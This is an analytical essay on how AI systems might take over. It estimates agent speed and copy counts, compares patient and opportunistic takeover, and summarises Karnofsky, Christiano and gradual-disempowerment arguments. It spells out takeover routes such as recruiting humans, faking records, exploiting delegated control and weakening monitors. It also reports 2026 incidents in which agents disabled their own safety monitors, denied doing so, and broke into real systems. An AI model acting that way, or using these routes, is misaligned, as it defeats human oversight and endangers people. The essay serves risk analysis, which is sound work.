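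Thinking speed is harder to compare, because much human thought never becomes words, and a model may write pages of reasoning about something a person would see at a glance. The time taken to finish a task is a better guide, and METR found that agents are only several times faster by that measure. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary too much with which company runs the model and how METR sets up the agent. Agents probably lose part of their advantage in writing speed while waiting for programs to run.

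The example's speed-up of 20 is therefore higher than METR's observations suggest, but lower than the one in AI 2027, where Agent-4 thinks about 50 times faster than people. With a speed-up of five, the 30-month plan would take 4.8 months.

### How many copies can run at once?

Milkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, does about an hour of expert labor in half an hour. By that estimate, a data center with 100,000 of these chips could do the work of 200,000 experts working around the clock. The estimate is rough, is based on older models, and covers only tasks that models can already do.

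*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that OpenAI as a whole could deploy tens of millions of "digital workers", again on a narrow set of tasks. *How Many Digital Workers Could Future AI Deploy?* (Fighter's World) says the method compares the amount of text OpenAI's models produce in a day with the amount a human worker can process in a day. The human amount is a guess, and any error in it changes the estimate proportionally. A year later, Epoch AI, which published the estimate, reported that the computing power companies are building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

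The number of copies can also grow quickly without new buildings. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold per year, so the same budget runs about 13 times as many equally able copies a year later. Particle.news' *Blackwell Runs Up to 20x More AI Agents per Megawatt Than Hopper* reports Nvidia's figure that the newer of these two Nvidia systems runs up to 20 times as many agent sessions on the same power. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the power capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, running 20 times as many copies through added power capacity alone would take about 43 months.

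These estimates count total work, which an AI could split between speed and copies in different ways. In the 30-month plan, 1,000 copies at 20 times human speed would do as much thinking per day as 10,000 copies at twice human speed or 100 copies at 200 times human speed. But the 10,000 copies would need 7.5 months to finish, while the 100 faster copies would need just over three. An AI that needed to finish sooner would therefore do better with fewer, faster copies, although hardware limits how fast each copy can run.

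### A day of searching DNA

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes a search in which many agents worked at once. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Anthropic asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems built around a certain type of enzyme. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions that used 215.6 million tokens, and filed 19 reports for people to read. One report described an enzyme next to a pattern of repeated DNA that an agent had noticed while reading raw DNA. The pattern resembled the one in CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

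A person would need more than five working years just to read that much text. At 100 tokens per second, one agent could have written it all in 25 days, about 28 times as long as the search took with 949 sessions. The real speedup could be lower, since the count may include text the agents only read, or higher, since a single agent would also have had to wait for each database search. One likely reason the speedup falls so far short of 949 is that many sessions couldn't start until earlier ones had found something to follow up.

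The biology took longer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), human scientists did all the laboratory work, and the enzyme system's function was still unknown ten days after the announcement. Credit for the discovery is disputed because a Copenhagen team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished findings with Claude. Anthropic says it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations.

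Anthropic also had Claude design binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that this has usually taken months per target in the past. Claude worked alone in sessions of up to 48 hours, using as much computing as 260 H100 chips running throughout. Laboratory tests were needed to show which designs worked. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives a success rate above 20% across 15 targets, with 90% on the best target and zero on the worst.

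The 48 hours also leave out some human preparation. EWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* describes a prompt of roughly 16,000 words and design tools that people had already built. An AI plotting a takeover would have no such instructions from experts who had done it before.

### When do teams help?

The formula assumes that copies can divide work without losing efficiency. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing single agents with small teams on six kinds of task, giving both the same total computing. On financial analysis, the best type of team raised the average score by 81%, from 0.35 to 0.63. One agent could study news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. On a planning game in which each step depends on the last, every type of team scored 39% to 70% lower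 than a single agent. To craft one item, a team might assign one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the item, when only the last job was necessary. Across all the tasks, the average effect of working in a team was about zero.

In the formula, extra copies don't speed up sequential thought, but these results suggest that using them for it can worsen performance. Kim and colleagues also estimate that agents working separately amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold when a coordinator checked their work.

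These results are weaker evidence about an AI with computing power to spare. Each team had a fixed amount of computing, so messages between agents left less for the task itself. An AI with a whole data center could have one copy do the sequential part at full strength and use the remaining computing power elsewhere. The experiments also measured success rather than elapsed time, and they used models from 2025. Stronger models may gain even less from teamwork, since teams tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time.

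Larger teams have more relationships to manage. Eight agents have 28 possible pairs, and a thousand have 499,500. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between one and 32 agents build web applications, and found that each agent used the least text in teams of about eight. That result is little evidence about whether a team of 32 finishes sooner. They then designed a structure in which most communication goes through a coordinator, who would need only 999 links in a team of a thousand. But this structure took longer to finish than the alternatives they tested, so an AI may have to choose between having fewer links to manage and finishing sooner.

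In the largest known case of agents organizing themselves, about 1,200 agents were behind the Hugging Face attack. This shows that agents can coordinate on that scale, but not how efficiently they did so.

### Numbers as a source of power

Many copies together could also have power that no single fast agent would have. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues in his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems wouldn't need to be smarter than people to defeat them. He assumes that developers create an AI able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, and that training it takes far more computing than running it. The computers used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's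 working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and perhaps grow to billions.

Karnofsky thinks people's ability to switch off the servers would make a takeover harder but probably wouldn't prevent it. The AIs could recruit people to rent property and servers for them, or fake their records so that a company believed they were working for it. With a secure base, they could develop weapons, build military equipment and break into other computer systems. Until then, they would mostly behave well and wait while companies kept adding more of them.

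Karnofsky makes a strong argument that human-level AI could be dangerous in large numbers if the copies cooperate, but he assumes that they would. If half of several hundred million copies worked for people instead, numbers alone wouldn't decide the outcome. His argument is also much better evidence of how powerful the copies could be than of how quickly they could take over. A hundred million remote workers could write software or search for security flaws quickly, but they would still need property, factories and robots, which take time to acquire or build.

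### The parts that have to wait

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, building a very large data center takes around two years and a few thousand construction workers. An AI whose plan required a new one could design it in an afternoon but would still wait most of those two years. The main argument that physical bottlenecks would dominate is that once thinking is fast, almost all the remaining time is spent waiting, so further gains in intelligence save little. In the 30-month plan, faster thinking raises the share of time spent waiting from 10% to 87%, and doubling the thinking speed again would save only a week.

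However, the waiting share isn't fixed, because an AI can choose a plan with less waiting in it. For example, it could break into a data center instead of building one. Three one-month waits take one month in total if they can all start together, but three months if each depends on the last. Better designs can also reduce the number of experiments. If one binder in five works, a laboratory can expect some successes from a small batch, but if one in a thousand works, it might need many rounds.

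An AI can also use the wait to think. At 20 times human speed, it could do five years of human thinking in three months and prepare for every likely result, though it would still have to wait to learn which one occurred.

Physical bottlenecks therefore seem likely to take up most of the time in a takeover that depends on the AI building its own industry. They matter much less if the AI only needs control of computers, weapons and organizations that already exist. In AI 2027's race ending, gaining control takes four months, and most of the construction comes later.

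### Shorter plans and shorter goals

Shortening a plan makes it worthwhile for less patient AIs. As calculated earlier, an AI with even odds of success and a payoff a thousand times larger than usual would wait about nine half-lives. To attempt the original 30-month plan, the AI would need a half-life of about 15 weeks. A half-life of 12 days would be enough for the 3.5-month version, and under three days would be enough for the 24-day version.

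This assumes that the AI discounts the future by calendar time. As Carlsmith suggested, a model might instead learn to measure time in computing steps or words of text. If it kept thinking at 20 times human speed throughout the 3.5-month plan, it would do 69 months' worth of thinking, more than twice as much as in the original 30-month plan, so the faster plan would require more patience. If it paused whenever it had to wait, each copy would do only about nine months' worth. The effect of speed on the range of AIs with a reason to attempt a takeover therefore depends on which kind of time they discount by, which nobody has measured.

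Working faster doesn't reduce the number of dependent steps, so a plan carried out in three weeks has as many points where an error could end it as the same plan carried out over three years. A faster agent can retry recoverable steps sooner, but it can't retry steps where failure is final. Dividing the work among copies may add dependent steps, since the system also has to assign the tasks, check the results and combine them.

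## Could an AI take over without a long-range plan?

People can remove some of a takeover's dependent steps by giving AI systems control of computers, money, weapons or research. If people had already done most of the preparation, an AI might take over without ever having planned to. This would be an opportunistic takeover, in which an AI acts on a chance it didn't plan for far in advance.

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay gave the example of a company that trains an AI to write business plans by imitating human experts. The AI ends up caring only about keeping one number in its computer's memory low during its current task. The number measures the AI's errors, so the AI normally does best by writing good plans. But if those plans succeed and the AI comes to control a lot of money and machinery by ordinary means, it may one day find that it can seize its own computer and change the number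 directly. It would then do so, even though it had never worked toward it. Another participant asked why an AI that predicts well wouldn't have built the seizure into its earlier plans. It would have had no reason to, because each earlier task had its own number, which a seizure months later would not lower.

A patient AI, such as Agent-5 in AI 2027, wants power before it has a chance to take it. Developers who can read its reasoning might discover this intention while it waits. An opportunistic AI has no plan to discover until a chance arrives, but it may be easier to catch with a fake opportunity because it has no reason to be on guard against one.

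Opportunistic takeover also differs from a gradual loss of human influence that no AI intends. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. An opportunistic takeover has a defining event that at least one AI intends to bring about.

### A little more at a time

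Carlsmith notes that an AI could take over without initially aiming to. It might want slightly more freedom, more resources or better odds of survival, as people who seek power often do. A manager who takes over one more department every year may end up running the company without having planned it. Each gain makes the next one easier, and none requires planning more than a year ahead.

This works only if each gain is worth having for its own sake, like the money and passwords that a relay of short-term agents might collect. It may also stop short of control. Carlsmith expects that the AIs in a takeover would at some point aim directly at taking over, and points out that human rebellions are often all-or-nothing. The manager can ask for one more department and carry on if refused, but someone who attempts even a small part of a coup cannot return to their old position. Small gains could therefore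 bring an AI close to control, but the last step would still require a deliberate decision and a good chance of success.

### Christiano's sudden breakdown

Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* describes a society that has handed much of its work to AI and loses control in two ways. In the first, AI systems pursue whatever people can measure. Figures for crime and economic growth keep improving while actual conditions get worse, and people gradually lose the ability to notice or correct this.

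In the second scenario, some AI systems seek influence. Training may keep these systems, along with others that have long-term goals, because being useful is a good way to get more responsibility. Occasionally one misbehaves openly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. People fix these small failures, perhaps so well that they never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them.

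In Christiano's scenario, people eventually depend on AI so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack disrupts some of the systems, and their failures disrupt others. The influence-seeking systems stop behaving well because good behavior is no longer the best way to gain influence. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that it is ignored.

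The systems in this story fall somewhere between patient and opportunistic. They want influence all along, so their goals must extend beyond their current task. But none of them has to cause the crisis, predict when it will happen, or prepare for it beyond doing its job.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would have reason to police one another. He pointed out that the world today might be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make such simultaneous coups likely. Wei Dai replied that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without any strong agreement to act together. Ngo thought that systems about as powerful as companies would find it hard to coordinate against everyone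 else, while systems about as powerful as countries would find it fairly easy.

Singh's theory of coups suggests how AI systems could act together without a shared plan. A crisis that every system can see might work like a broadcast by coup plotters, convincing each system that the others are about to defect, without anyone having to arrange it. But if the systems already expect each other to stay loyal, the crisis could equally reinforce that expectation.

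One reader became less confident in the essay after returning to it later, because it doesn't explain what the failing systems do, or whether they would need to control armies to make the damage permanent. The complaint is fair. Without those details, readers can't count the steps in Christiano's breakdown as they can in AI 2027. Christiano thought at the time that people would most likely solve the underlying problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

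### Losing influence when no AI wants it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even if no AI seeks power in a coordinated way. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did nearly all the work, most wages would disappear, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

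Competition would drive the process. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose customers and investors to one that didn't. People might try to use the government to protect their place in the economy, but the companies replacing them would spend their growing wealth on influencing the government and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think all this could happen while the economy boomed and most people felt prosperous. In a worse version, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities.

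Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In them, society slides toward disaster without serious opposition, which is not how people have usually responded to disruptive technology. Jedlička expects people to organize, fight over what AI means for them and sometimes reverse course. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the AI arrives.

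Jedlička's argument makes a smooth slide less likely, but it doesn't show that the people who resist would win. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that strikes and boycotts lose their force as the economy stops needing people, resistance has a much better chance early on. A violent conflict over AI could also be the kind of shock that sets off the breakdown Christiano describes.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI to plan ahead. Under Carlsmith's narrower definition, it isn't a takeover, because people give the power away. But even if the process went only halfway, leaving AI systems running a society's companies and much of its government, an opportunistic AI would have far more to seize than it would today.

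### What the October 2026 disclosures show

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorized actions when circumstances allowed, apparently without planning them in advance. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that two OpenAI agents doing routine programming jobs weakened the systems that watch for misbehavior. Both considered whether to leave the safeguards in place, then interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One had been told not to send messages during a search, and took this as a reason to switch off alerts to the security team. The other removed its monitor and then denied it.

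OpenAI says its agents may have disabled their safety monitors out of "benign" over-persistence, meaning they were too determined to finish their work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company has not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring, and has seen several other agents launch software with the monitoring turned off.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, worked around restrictions on data, and got past limits on its own web tool. Anthropic found that these cases had little effect on the outside world and considers them much less severe than four earlier ones.

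In the four earlier cases, Anthropic had told its agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. While trying to solve their assigned exercises, the agents used this unplanned opening to break into real organizations' systems. One agent stopped when it realized that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same attack.

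These events are strong evidence that an AI can do something seriously unauthorized without long preparation, but they are still very far from seizing control. In Anthropic's four cases, each agent worked alone, and the company found no sign that any of them had a goal beyond finishing its task. To take over, AI systems would have to gain enough computers, money and weapons to stop people from taking those resources back, and they would need a reason to keep them. An agent that turns off an alert just to finish its task has removed one obstacle but has no further goal to pursue.

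However, an AI agent that doesn't seek power could create an opening for one that does by weakening monitoring, which was one of the obstacles to the rogue deployments that METR studied.

### Why a chance may not be enough

Openings large enough for a takeover may be rare and may close quickly. Suppose they last a month on average and are equally likely to close on any given day. A two-week plan would fit into about 63% of them, but a six-month plan would fit into only one in 400. An AI that has not prepared in advance would therefore have to rely on a plan it could carry out quickly.

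An opportunistic AI has to recognize an opening and judge its odds correctly without having tested anything. It can't wait for its odds to improve, as a patient AI could. Running thousands of copies would make it more likely that one of them notices an opening, but also that one mistakes a bad opening for a good one, acts on it, and alerts everybody.

An AI that makes small grabs for power can be caught before it gets a larger chance, and it ends up further from control if it then loses more access than it gained. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused training in some environments to strengthen their isolation and add real-time monitoring. Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During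 Internal Tests* (2026).

But people can't correct a problem until they discover it, which can take months. One of Anthropic's four cases happened in January 2026, and the company didn't find it until August at the earliest. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also took months to discover or disclose two incidents it rated critical. A takeover as fast as the one in AI 2027's race ending could be complete within that time.

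Faster monitoring would help, and Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behavior in its four cases. But another type of monitor, which reads agents' reasoning afterward, would have missed the worst case because the agent's repeated reasoning that its surroundings were simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

The hardest part of an opportunistic takeover may be keeping control afterward. The soldiers who seized power in Ghana in 1979 with almost no planning soon gave it up. An AI that had just taken over a country's computers would have to keep the electricity on, deal with other AI systems and survive attempts to switch it off, without having thought about any of this.

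An AI could do much of that thinking after seizing control, since closed-loop replanning works as well then as it does beforehand. From then on, it would need to be able to plan ahead, even if it had never used that ability for this purpose. It would also need a goal that made lasting control worth the effort, and the AI that cares about one number has no such goal.

### Delegation in place of planning

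If two worlds contained the same AI, with the same skills and goals, it would need a shorter plan to take over in the world where people had already delegated more power to AI systems.

In the first world, the AI writes software and does research, and people approve every important change. To take over, it would have to escape its developer's computers, earn money, find other computers to run on, recruit helpers and gain influence over armed forces, all without anyone stopping it. In the second world, copies of the AI already run the data centers, company payments, security monitoring and most military equipment. To take over, they would only have to lock people out and keep them out.

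Suppose the first plan has ten critical steps and takes two years, while the second has two critical steps and takes two weeks. Each step has a 90% chance of success, and completing either plan is worth a thousand times as much to the AI as behaving well. The table uses the calculation of openings above and the earlier formula for how long an AI would be willing to wait.

| | Little delegation | Extensive delegation |
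|---|---|---|
| Critical steps left | 10 | 2 |
| Time needed | 2 years | 2 weeks |
| Chance that every step succeeds | 35% | 81% |
| Share of one-month openings that last long enough | Practically none | 63% |
| Shortest half-life that makes the attempt worthwhile | 12 weeks | 1.5 days |

In the first world, only an AI with a long-range plan is a serious danger, because chance opportunities pass far too quickly to be useful. In the second, people have already done the years of preparation, so an AI that cares mainly about the current week could attempt a takeover it first thought of that morning. It would also find control easier to keep, because it already knows how to run the power stations and the payroll.

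All the numbers are invented, and the second column applies only if people have delegated everything that matters. If they had kept control of one thing, such as physical switches for the data centers, and the AI had only a 10% chance of getting past it, the AI's chance of success would fall from 81% to about 8%. Dividing control among AI systems with different goals could help in a similar way, because no single system could lock people out without the others. That protection would disappear if the systems found it in their interest to act together.

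In reality, people would probably delegate more to an AI that had earned their trust, so the AI in the second world might well be safer than the one in the first. But a good record is limited evidence, because an opportunistic AI would behave well until it had a large opening, and until then its record would match that of an AI that would never use one.

People could also take some power back from the AI, but the more they depend on it, the more they would lose by doing so. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, a company or country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so people might be least willing to take power back when they most need to.
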